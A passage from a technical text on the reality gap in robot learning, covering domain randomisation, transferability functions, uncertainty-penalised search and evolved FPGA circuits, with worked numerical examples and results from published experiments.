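Researchers in robot learning call a similar method domain randomisation. As before, *J*(θ, ξ) is the expected score of controller θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and *p*(ξ) is the probability distribution from which the program draws these parameters. Ordinary training maximises the score for one fixed ξ. Domain randomisation looks for

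$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

In practice, the search can only average over a finite sample of ξ, which is where the simulation optimisation bias comes from.

Suppose that a simulated robot can use one of two gaits. A steady gait covers 6 metres whatever the friction. A skipping gait exploits an error in the contact model, but the error appears only when the friction coefficient is between 0.49 and 0.51. The skipping gait then covers 10 metres, and otherwise it covers 1 metre. If the simulator draws the coefficient evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, it lands in the narrow window 5% of the time, so the skipping gait's expected distance is

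$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.45 \text{ metres}$$

| Gait | Friction fixed at 0.50 | Friction drawn from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 m | 6 m |
| Skipping | 10 m | 1.45 m |

Randomising the friction makes the search select the steady gait instead of the exploit. The search selects the exploit only if the coefficient falls in the window more than five times in nine, so a small range is enough, provided it contains the window and is wider than 0.036. This works even if nobody knows that the error exists.

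However, averaging doesn't protect against exploits with enormous scores. If the faulty contact flung the robot 1,000 metres, the skipping gait would average about 51 metres and win, even though it fails 95% of the time. Errors like those in Sims's collision code can have this effect. Capping the score of each trial would help. With a cap of 20 metres, the skipping gait would average only 1.95 metres.

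Luck is another problem. If each fitness test is a single trial, the skipping gait meets the right friction in one test out of 20 and beats the steady gait, so a large population will always contain some candidates that were just lucky. If each test averages ten trials, the skipping gait needs the right friction in at least six of them to win, which happens about three times in a million. Jakobi used ten trials in the T-maze and retested parents whenever they produced offspring, so a lucky score didn't last.

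### OpenAI's robot hand

The comparison missing from Jakobi's work came two decades later, from reinforcement learning. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained controllers for a five-fingered robot hand at the AI company OpenAI. The hand has 24 joints, and motors in its base move them through tendons. It had to turn a block on its palm to one given orientation after another. A run ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation or completed 50 rotations.

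They calibrated the simulator first, but it remained a rough approximation. It moved the joints directly, without tendons, and treated all contacts as rigid. They then changed it in three ways:

- **Physics.** At the start of each training run of the simulated hand, the program multiplied masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, joint damping by 0.3 to 3 and the size of the object by 0.95 to 1.05. Many of the ranges were centred on calibrated values.
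- **Unmodelled effects.** They added slack in the joints, delayed commands, temporary loss of the markers that track the fingertips, and small random pushes on the object.
- **Observation noise.** They added random errors to the measured positions of the fingertips and the object.

To find out which changes mattered, they trained five controllers, leaving out different groups of changes. Each controller then had ten runs on the real hand. They alternated between controllers in case the hand changed over time. The number of rotations in a row was:

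| Training | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Without varied physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No changes | 0 | 1.1 |

This is much better evidence for randomisation than Jakobi's experiments. The row without varied physics is the clearest. That simulator had the same calibrated values and added effects as the fully randomised one, and differed only in keeping its parameters fixed. Its controller never managed more than seven rotations, while the fully randomised simulator's controller reached 50 in its best run. The row without unmodelled effects is harder to interpret, because slack and delays exist in the real hand. Adding them makes the simulator more realistic as well as more varied, so this row supports matching as much as randomisation.

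There was only one controller per row, and the best one's runs ranged from 1 rotation to 50, so the exact medians don't mean much. But the difference between training with all the changes and training with none is too large for this to matter. The randomised controller still lost a lot on transfer, with its median falling from 50 rotations (the maximum) in simulation to 13 on the hand.

Randomisation also increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same performance in simulation, from about 3 years to about 100. On several thousand processor cores, this took 1.5 hours of real time without randomisation and 50 hours with it.

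A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same type of hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out the moves, and the controller had to carry them out. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, widens the ranges as the controller improves, so training starts with easy variations and gets steadily harder. They report that controllers trained this way transferred much better, and that the hand could solve the cube.

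Akkaya and colleagues also improved the simulator's calibration. When they sent the same commands to the real and the simulated hand, the joints moved visibly differently. On the real hand, as on a human one, the middle joint of a finger bends before the end joint, but the old simulator bent both by about the same amount. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb, then fitted the parameters to recordings. They say this improved performance significantly, so a closer match to the hardware helped even in the best-known success of domain randomisation.

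### Current practice

For legged robots, researchers now usually combine the two approaches. Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomisation with some of the most impressive results in robotics, including four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. They write that it reduces the need for painstaking calibration, but they also call calibration crucial for walking robots. They generally recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible, then training controllers that can cope with what remains. Hwangbo and colleagues did both with their four-legged robot. In the humanoid tests of Gao and colleagues, randomisation alone did worse than a corrected simulator.

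Many walking controllers also estimate which version of the robot they are controlling. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method called rapid motor adaptation, in which training uses information available only in the simulator, such as exact physical parameters. A network learns to infer a compact description of the robot's current dynamics, and the controller adjusts its movements accordingly. For humanoid walking, Radosavovic and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with such information, then trained a second controller to copy the teacher using only what real sensors can measure.

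*Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), a paper on robot hands, gives an idea of typical settings. It describes multiplying joint stiffness and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 3. Each of the simulated robots running in parallel keeps the same factors throughout training. The controller therefore trains on only as many combinations as there are robots, which limits how well they represent the full range.

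*DexMani* (2026) varies colours, lighting, camera position and image brightness during training, and adds noise to the joint and touch sensors. Both in simulation and on the real hand, the controller receives only a signal of whether there is contact, not the force of the touch. This resembles Jakobi's treatment of brightness, because the controller can't depend on the exact force if it never receives it. Andrychowicz and colleagues went further and withheld the readings of the hand's own touch and joint sensors from the controller, because the sensors' noise would have been hard to simulate.

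### Errors that every version shares

Random variation stops a controller from depending on an error only if the error differs between versions of the simulator. If all versions contain the same fault, the controller can depend on it in every trial.

Randomisation would not have removed the advantage that Sims's swimmers gained by twitching fast. In the simple case of a block on a spring, his integrator multiplied the energy by 1 + ω²Δ*t*² at each step. Varying the masses, the stiffness of the spring and even the length of the time step would have changed how much energy the block gained, but the factor is greater than 1 for every combination.

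Omissions can survive in the same way. OpenAI's simulated hands had no screw holes, but on the real hand the edge of an object sometimes got caught in one. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a ball and never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they hadn't varied any of the parameters that govern rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small details like the screw holes. Learning to handle these problems couldn't raise the score, because they never came up in training. This differs from cases where the search exploits an error for a higher score.

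The usual remedy is to add disturbances that stand in for whatever the simulator leaves out, which was the purpose of the random pushes on the block. They probably help a controller recover from many kinds of small surprises, but a random push is a poor imitation of a hole that catches an edge in the same place each time.

Jakobi's answer is to find all the implementation aspects and vary each one. He admits that finding them is the hardest part of the method, because many are side effects of programming decisions and are difficult to spot. Somebody who knew about all of them could probably also correct at least some of them.

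### Ranges that are too wide

A wide range is more likely to include the real robot, but it also asks more of the controller. Suppose that a walking robot falls if its speed in metres per second exceeds twice the friction coefficient μ. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.5, so the robot could safely walk at 1 metre per second. If the controller can't sense the friction and the score punishes falls severely, it has to choose a speed that is safe on the most slippery floor in the range:

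$$v = 2\,\mu_{\min}$$

The robot walks at 0.8 metres per second when friction is drawn from 0.4 to 0.6, but at only 0.2 metres per second when the range is 0.1 to 0.9.

A wide range can lead to a cautious controller or a reckless one, depending on the score for a failure. If a fall simply scores zero, the best average over the wider range comes from walking at 0.9 metres per second and falling on 44% of the floors.

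Jakobi says that too much variation will prevent reliable controllers from evolving, and the failed runs with the earlier type of camera network are probably an example. Too much randomness in the simulated Doom game did similar harm.

One remedy is to give the controller a memory, so that it can work out what conditions it is in. In the walking example, a robot that tests the floor with its first few steps could then walk at 1 metre per second on the real floor, however wide the range was in training. OpenAI's controllers had such a memory. After five simulated seconds with the block, its contents could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the controller with memory had a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3 and 3.5 for two controllers without it, which often got stuck until the time ran out. These tests were run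 at different times, so changes in the hand may have contributed to the gap. When training used no randomisation, memory made no difference in simulation.

Memory also slightly weakens the protection against exploits. In the friction example, a controller with memory could test the floor, skip when the coefficient is between 0.49 and 0.51, and walk steadily otherwise. It would average up to 6.2 metres, a little more than the steady gait. This does no harm on a real floor unless the coefficient is in that range, in which case the controller would start skipping and fail, because the real floor doesn't have the simulator's error.

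Automatic domain randomisation addresses the learning problem differently, by widening the ranges only when the controller can handle the current ones. But success in simulation only shows how much variation the controller can tolerate, which may differ from how much it will need to tolerate on the hardware.

### Deciding what to vary

Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing which features to vary or how. They say that applying his idea often takes a lot of experiments and fine-tuning of the simulator, which is the kind of work optimisation algorithms are supposed to save. They also say it is hard to know how to add noise when evolving gaits for legged robots.

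Jakobi largely concedes the first point, describing his rules as guidelines rather than a step-by-step recipe. On the second, he reports that a minimal simulation produced controllers that made a real eight-legged robot walk smoothly and turn away from obstacles. This shows that minimal simulations can work for legged robots, but not that people without his skill could build them. The T-maze simulator depended on noticing that a junction looks like two corridors to a sensor with a range of 8 centimetres, and no general method would have suggested that.

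Domain randomisation makes it easier to choose what to vary, because a modern simulator already has a list of parameters and a researcher can vary most of them without deciding which ones the behaviour needs. The choice still seems to matter. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed their variations for the block and later gave one of their controllers extra training on an eight-sided prism. That controller achieved a median of 30 rotations in simulation but only 5 on the real hand. The researchers think additional kinds of variation might have helped.

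Jakobi suggests that builders set the width of the ranges according to how inaccurate they think the simulator is. Measurements can replace some of this guesswork. Andrychowicz and colleagues centred many ranges on calibrated values but chose the widths themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two methods that rely more on data. Tiboni and colleagues estimate the best ranges from existing recordings of the real system, while Chebotar and colleagues use data from the real robot to update the simulator's parameters during training.

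Setting the ranges from data makes randomisation a form of calibration that produces a range instead of a single value. This should avoid much of the caution that comes from preparing for impossible robots, while still removing exploits that need an exact value. It also brings back a weakness of calibration, because Aljalbout and colleagues note that the ranges of Tiboni and colleagues can compensate for effects the simulator leaves out. As with the arm whose fitted friction made up for other errors, such a range may be right for the recorded movements but wrong for the ones the search later finds.

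## Keeping the search where the simulator is accurate

Calibration and randomisation both change the simulator. Mouret and colleagues left theirs unchanged and used a few trials on the robot to learn which of its predictions to trust. A search can then avoid solutions whose behaviour the simulator predicts poorly, so the simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere.

### One search space, mapped twice

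They worked with the quadruped whose gait depends on only two parameters, *p*₁ and *p*₂. They first used the usual method, evolving gaits in simulation and running the best one on the robot. Over ten runs, the best gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation (standard deviation 55) and 411 in reality (standard deviation 425). With a spread that large, some of the gaits probably walked quite well on the robot while others hardly moved. Their simulated scores were too similar to distinguish the good gaits from the bad ones.

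With just two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could test the whole search space. They ran 5,500 gaits on the robot, about 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator, then interpolated between them. As far as they know, nobody had made such a pair of maps before.

The simulated map has four main peaks. The real map is noisier but simpler, and seems to have only one important peak. Both maps have a large area of low fitness, but their high areas overlap only in a small zone, on one of the simulated peaks. In one corner, gaits score very well in simulation but very badly on the robot, so a search that climbs there ends with a useless gait.

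The zone of overlap still contains many gaits that cover more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, which is about as good as hand-tuned gaits. These gaits look much the same on the robot as in the simulator. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a decent gait, but nothing in the search favoured the one peak that also existed on the real robot.

Mouret and colleagues build on the hypothesis that, for many physical systems, engineers can make a simulator that is accurate for some of the possible solutions. If this is right, simulators don't need to match the hardware as closely as the argument for matching claims. A simulator can be badly wrong about most of its peaks and still be useful if the search avoids those peaks.

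### The transferability function

A transferability function gives every candidate a score for how well the simulation of it matches reality. For the quadruped, Mouret and colleagues computed two versions. One compares the distances covered in simulation and reality. The other compares the whole path of the robot's centre, *c*, through space:

$$T(x) = -\sum_t \left\| c_t^{\text{sim}}(x) - c_t^{\text{real}}(x) \right\|^2$$

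Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a better match. The second version is stricter, because a gait can cover the right distance along the wrong path. Both versions gave low scores to the misleading corner and high scores to a large part of the other high-scoring area.

Computing *T* directly requires a robot trial for every gait, which would defeat the purpose of a simulator. The transferability approach therefore estimates it from a few trials:

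1. Before the first generation, run a few gaits on the robot and measure how far each one's path differs from the simulated path.
2. Describe each tested gait by three numbers from its simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the robot's final heading.
3. Predict the transferability of every untested gait from the tested gaits with similar descriptions.
4. Evolve the population of 40 gaits towards two objectives at once, simulated distance and predicted transferability.
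5. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, and add the result to the data.
6. After 200 generations, discard the gaits whose predicted transferability is below a chosen threshold, and keep the one with the greatest simulated distance.

The prediction in step 3 uses inverse distance weighting. In its usual form, if *b* is the description of an untested gait and *b*ᵢ are those of the tested ones, it is

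$$\hat T(b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, T_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\|b-b_i\|^2}$$

In step 4, the algorithm compares gaits on each objective separately instead of adding the two together. One gait beats another only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The population therefore comes to hold a range of compromises, with fast gaits that may not transfer at one end and slower ones that probably will at the other.

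### Results on the robot

Mouret and colleagues compared this approach with four others, running each at least ten times:

| Method | Use of the robot | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | None during the search | Large drop from the simulated distance |
| Simulation, then local search | 10 steps of small adjustments | Better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
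| Evolution on the robot | 4 gaits for 5 generations, or 20 trials | About as good as the surrogate models |
| Surrogate model, which predicts fitness from robot trials | About 10 trials | Better than simulation only, not significantly better than evolution on the robot |
| Transferability approach | About 10 trials | Best of the five (p ≤ 0.006) |

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports distances of 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality for the transferability approach. Without any improvement to the simulator, the resulting gait travels slightly less far in simulation than the one from the ordinary search, but more than twice as far on the robot.

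The best possible distance was about 1.5 metres on both maps, so the approach found a good gait but not the best one. The quadruped was also a favourable case, with only two parameters and many good gaits where the simulator is accurate. Mouret and colleagues report similar results for a second task, based on Jakobi's T-maze. But if a simulator is wrong about all the good solutions to a problem, the approach will steer the search away from them. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review that covers the approach, says the model's accuracy still limits the design process.

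### Why mismatch may be easier to predict than fitness

Mouret and colleagues argue for using the ten trials to predict how wrong the simulator is, rather than to predict fitness directly. A model that takes a gait's parameters and predicts how far the robot will walk is in effect a new simulator, and would have to capture the mechanics of a jointed robot. A learning algorithm is unlikely to discover those mechanics from so few trials, and the existing simulator already includes them.

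Predicting where a simulator will fail can be much simpler than correcting it. Some simulated robots leap unrealistically into the air when they hit the ground, and a limit on the height of the robot's centre is enough to rule them out. A limit on frequency might rule out gaits that are too fast to simulate. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis add that some errors are impossible to correct within a given simulator. A model without aerodynamics can't reproduce the effect of air, but a few trials on the real robot may show which movements the air disturbs.

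This argument works only if a rough prediction of the simulator's error is enough. Real performance *f* is the simulated score *s* minus that error, so anyone who could predict the error exactly could also predict *f* exactly. The advantage comes from predicting only whether the error is large, which is easier.

A transferability function measures the size of the simulator's error but not its direction. The best of the flapping wings produced far more lift than its simulator had predicted, and the function would count this as a bad mismatch. A search that avoids all large errors therefore also excludes candidates that would perform much better on hardware than in simulation.

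### Choosing among thousands of gaits after damage

When a robot breaks a leg but its simulator still models the intact body, the reality gap is unusually large. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) applied the transferability approach to this problem on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Gaits that rely on a broken leg perform very differently in the simulator and on the robot, so a search for transferable gaits avoids them without anyone having to diagnose the damage.

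Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, moved all the simulation to before the damage. They used a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 36 parameters, and built a large collection of varied gaits with an algorithm called MAP-Elites (the search that found the elbow-walking gait):

1. Sort gaits into types by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, in steps of 25%. Five possible values for each of six legs give 15,625 types.
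2. Simulate 400 random gaits for five seconds each, and store the fastest of each type.
3. Pick a stored gait at random, give each of its parameters a 5% chance of changing, and simulate the result.
4. Store the new gait if its type is still empty or if it is faster than the stored one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total reaches 40 million gaits.

This took two weeks on a 16-core computer and would have taken over six years of walking on the robot. It filled about 13,000 of the types. The team then damaged the robot and let it choose from the collection in a series of short trials:

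1. Run the most promising gait for five seconds, and measure its speed with the robot's camera.
2. Compare this speed with the simulated one, and correct the predictions for that gait and for similar gaits.
3. Stop when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process makes the corrections. After one trial of gait χ, and ignoring measurement noise, its new prediction for gait *x* is

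$$\mu(x) = s(x) + k(x,\chi)\left[f(\chi) - s(\chi)\right]$$

where *k* is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose that a gait should reach 0.30 metres per second according to the simulator, and the damaged robot manages 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 to it then loses half of the difference, or 0.10. If the robot has lost a leg, a few failures like this lower the predictions for many gaits that use the leg, and the gaits that barely use it move to the top.

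The team tried each condition 40 times, using eight separately evolved collections. As a comparison, they also ran a standard hand-designed gait. The median speeds in metres per second were:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
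| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with damage, a typical run took eight trials and 66 seconds. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it can't adapt. A more informative comparison is with a similar algorithm that searched the 36 parameters directly, without the collection, and failed to find working gaits. Cully and colleagues made this comparison on a simulated damaged robot, because months of such trials would have worn out or broken the real one. Even so, the results on the real robot show that a simulator can be very useful even when it models the wrong body, if it supplies enough different options.

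The method can fail when the movements that would work are too different from those in the collection. This happened in a second experiment, in which an eight-jointed arm had to drop a ball into a bin. The team tested 14 kinds of damage 15 times each. For 12 of them, the gripper came within five centimetres of the centre of the bin every time. For the other two, it did so in only 60% and 80% of the runs.

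Unlike the transferability function, these corrections keep the direction of the error, so a gait that does better than predicted moves up in the ranking. Gaits that exploit simulator errors can still enter the collection because only the best simulated gait of each type is kept. With 40 million tests for 13,000 types, each stored gait has outperformed about 3,000 others on average. If it did so through a simulator error, it may have displaced a gait of the same type that didn't rely on one. Even so, the robot would lack a good option only if this happened in almost every type.

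To choose the next gait to test, the robot looks for the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ is a small positive number (0.05 for the walking robot). Uncertain gaits therefore get a bonus. This makes sense when a trial takes eight seconds and improves the other predictions, but not when someone has to pick a final controller without testing it.

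### Subtracting the estimated error

For that choice, uncertainty should count against a candidate. Let *u*(*x*) be an estimate of how large the simulator's error is for candidate *x*. The search then maximises

$$s(x) - \lambda\, u(x)$$

where λ controls how cautious it is. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary search in the simulator.

If *u* is never smaller than the true error, the penalty comes with a guarantee. Take λ = 1, let *x̂* be the candidate that the search picks and let *x*\* be the one that is really best. Then

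$$f(\hat x) \;\geq\; s(\hat x) - u(\hat x) \;\geq\; s(x^*) - u(x^*) \;\geq\; f(x^*) - 2u(x^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because *u* is at least as large as the error, and the middle step holds because the search preferred *x̂*. The search's choice is therefore worse than the best candidate by at most twice the best candidate's estimated error, however wrong the simulator is about the other candidates.

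Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning in a simulator that is itself learned from recordings. They subtract the penalty from the reward *r* at every time step:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *r*_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. They show that a controller's penalised score is never higher than its real score if *u* is at least as large as the error in the predicted probabilities of the next state.

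This value of λ can make the penalty very severe. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so if the predicted probabilities could be off by one percentage point, the penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward. In practice, researchers tune λ.

A λ that is too small gives little protection. In the earlier example of a well-simulated and a badly simulated half, the typical errors were 0.5 and 2, and the best simulated scores were 3.40 and 6.79. Subtracting the typical error (λ = 1) leaves 2.90 and 4.79, so the badly simulated candidate still wins. The well-simulated candidate wins only if λ is above 2.26. The typical error is too small a penalty because the winner's error is larger than typical, averaging 5.4 in the badly simulated half.

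### When the search exploits the estimate

The guarantee depends on *u* being large enough for every candidate. Nobody can check this because, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, calculating the true error would require knowing the real dynamics. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the true error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO trains several networks that each predict a range for the next state, and takes the widest range as *u*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another common choice, how much the networks' predictions differ.

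Any such estimate will be too low for some candidates. If the simulator overrates one of these, the candidate keeps its undeserved score and receives almost no penalty. The search maximises the score minus the penalty, so it favours overrated candidates whose errors the estimate misses.

An imperfect estimate may help only a little, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates trigger a bug that adds more to the score than any difference in true performance could, and that they are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. True performance follows the same standard normal distribution as before.

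| Penalty | Where the winner comes from | Winner's true performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 that trigger the bug | 2.51 |
| Catches 95% of them | About 5 that it misses | about 1.2 |
| Catches all of them | The 900 honest candidates | 3.21 |

Catching 95% of the exploits makes the result worse than catching none, because the search then picks the best of five candidates instead of the best of 100. Even a penalty that catches each exploit with 99% probability misses at least one in 63% of searches. This example is harsh because it assumes that each missed exploit escapes the penalty completely and that nobody tests anything on the hardware until the end. If someone runs the leading candidate on the robot during the search, each missed exploit that takes the lead provides new data for updating *u*.

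The transferability approach does update its estimates, but it tests the gait that differs most from the others, which may not be the leading one. Also, for a gait unlike any the robot has tried, the weights in the formula for *T̂* become nearly equal, so the gait's predicted transferability approaches the average of the measured values when it should be low. A Gaussian process is safer because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The quadruped's search, with only two parameters and a few robot trials, apparently didn't run into this problem, but a larger search might.

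### Simulators that report their own confidence

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis found no notable gain in accuracy from the three physics engines their group tried. They propose that future simulators themselves return two numbers for each candidate, the predicted fitness and the confidence in that prediction. Confidence should be low for very dynamic movements and for movements that depend heavily on details such as the exact friction of the floor. They suggest two ways of calculating this confidence.

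One way to keep the search where the simulator is accurate is to simulate each candidate many times with slightly different simulator parameters, and report the mean and variance of its scores. Domain randomisation already runs these simulations but normally uses only the average. The spread can catch exploits that survive averaging. The gait that occasionally flew 1,000 metres averaged 51 metres, with a standard deviation of 218. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −167, so the steady gait that reliably travels 6 metres ranks higher. But a fault shared by every version of the simulator doesn't spread the scores, so the reported confidence stays high.

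The other suggestion is a shared online database in which researchers record what a simulator predicted and what the robot did. This could reveal faults common to all versions of the simulator, because it compares the simulator with reality instead of comparing its versions with each other. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis point out that many people would have to use the same simulator. These users would probably also need similar robots.

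In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built such a confidence estimate into a learned simulator. They trained a network on recordings, without a physics engine, to predict the next sensor readings of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network had five separate output stages that each made a prediction, and the variance between the five predictions served as *u*. As the network predicted further ahead from its own output, *u* rose along with the actual error.

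They then trained walking controllers with different values of λ, using recordings of an expert controller. With λ at 0.5 or below, the controllers scored highest inside the learned simulator but failed badly on what Li and colleagues call real dynamics, where the robot had unintended collisions or couldn't walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, the controllers stayed close to movements the network could predict well and became too cautious. A value in between worked best. Li and colleagues also report running a controller trained this way on the physical robot, which they believe is a first for walking learned entirely from recordings with a learned model.

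The intermediate λ worked, so the search evidently found no serious way around the penalty at that value. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO, which uses this kind of penalty, often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the recordings contain it. Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues could not have found the right value from scores inside their learned simulator, because the controllers that failed had scored well there.

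## Evolving directly on the hardware

Testing every candidate on the hardware itself gives the closest possible match between test system and hardware, and it eliminates simulator error. But researchers who evolved electronic circuits on real chips in the 1990s found that the circuits relied on accidental features of one particular chip or laboratory.

### Thompson's tone detector

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can rewrite at any time. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each able to compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, where 1,800 bits determined what the cells computed and how they were connected. No setting of these bits could damage the chip, so evolution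 could try any of them.

The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would time the waves with a clock, or with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson provided neither. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't distinguish the tones.

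Each fitness test took about five seconds:

1. Reset the chip and load the candidate's 1,800 bits.
2. Play ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order.
3. Add up (integrate) the output voltage over each burst *t*, which gives a reading *i*ₜ.
4. Compare the readings for the two tones.

The fitness was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

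where *S*₁ and *S*₁₀ are the bursts of 1 and 10 kilohertz. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ correct for an error in the measuring equipment. The integrator read the two tones slightly differently (by about 0.7%, judging from the constants), so a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score. Without the correction, Thompson found, evolution got stuck on these useless circuits. Even without a simulator, something has to measure performance, and a search can exploit its errors too.

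The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input. After 2,800, its only fault was some rapid flickering during one of the tones, and by about 4,100 the last visible spikes were gone. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after 250,000 tests. Playing the tones for these tests took about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

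### What the circuit depended on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

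Later measurements showed that the unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delays are critical. They also showed that all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output is correct for the length of the pulse. One guess is that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges in the meantime. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips worked.

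An FPGA's cells are supposed to output only 0 or 1, but they are made of transistors, whose voltages can take any value in between. Digital designers follow rules, such as making all parts wait for a common clock, so that they can ignore the in-between states. Thompson deliberately left out these rules, and evolution used the transistors' actual behavior.

That behaviour changes with temperature. During evolution the chip was at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31 °C, the finished circuit's output was a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kilohertz, which left a good safety margin. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and at each extreme the output for one of the two tones was no longer steady.

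The best circuit depended on the part of the chip where it had evolved. When he loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, that circuit's fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse when it was later tested on a second chip of the same type.

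### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

The manufacturer soon discontinued Thompson's chip, and newer FPGAs came with secret or encrypted configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, say that this kind of experiment then stopped for nearly two decades. They could resume it because hobbyists and researchers had worked out the format of the iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

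They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four iCE40 chips of the same model. It ran at 9.37 megahertz on the slowest and 9.91 on the fastest, a spread of almost 6%. They then repeated one of Thompson's earlier tasks, evolving a circuit that produces a set number of pulses per second. If *f* is the number wanted and *n* the number counted, the fitness is

$$F = \frac{1}{|f-n|}$$

After 100 generations, they loaded the best circuit onto three other chips. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a different frequency, around 30 kilohertz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, though it recovered as the chip cooled. When they chilled the chip to 7 °C, it gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

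This circuit depended on its chip far more than Thompson's tone detector did. However, this was only one circuit, tested on three other chips, and it didn't work very well on its own chip, where the frequency wandered by up to 100 hertz. Whitley and colleagues suspect, among other things, that one second of counting was too short to enforce regular pulses. Part of the problem is also a misspecified fitness formula, which has nothing to do with the silicon. The formula ignores the spacing of the pulses, so an irregular circuit can score as well as a regular one if it produces the right count.

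*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone detector on an iCE40 by adapting Thompson's set-up to the newer chip, so his result wasn't specific to the chip he used.

### The oscillator that was a radio

Thompson's circuit relied on its own chip. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that relied on other equipment in the laboratory. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. He wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator without capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. The fitness was

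$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f^* - |f^*-f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[2mm] a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

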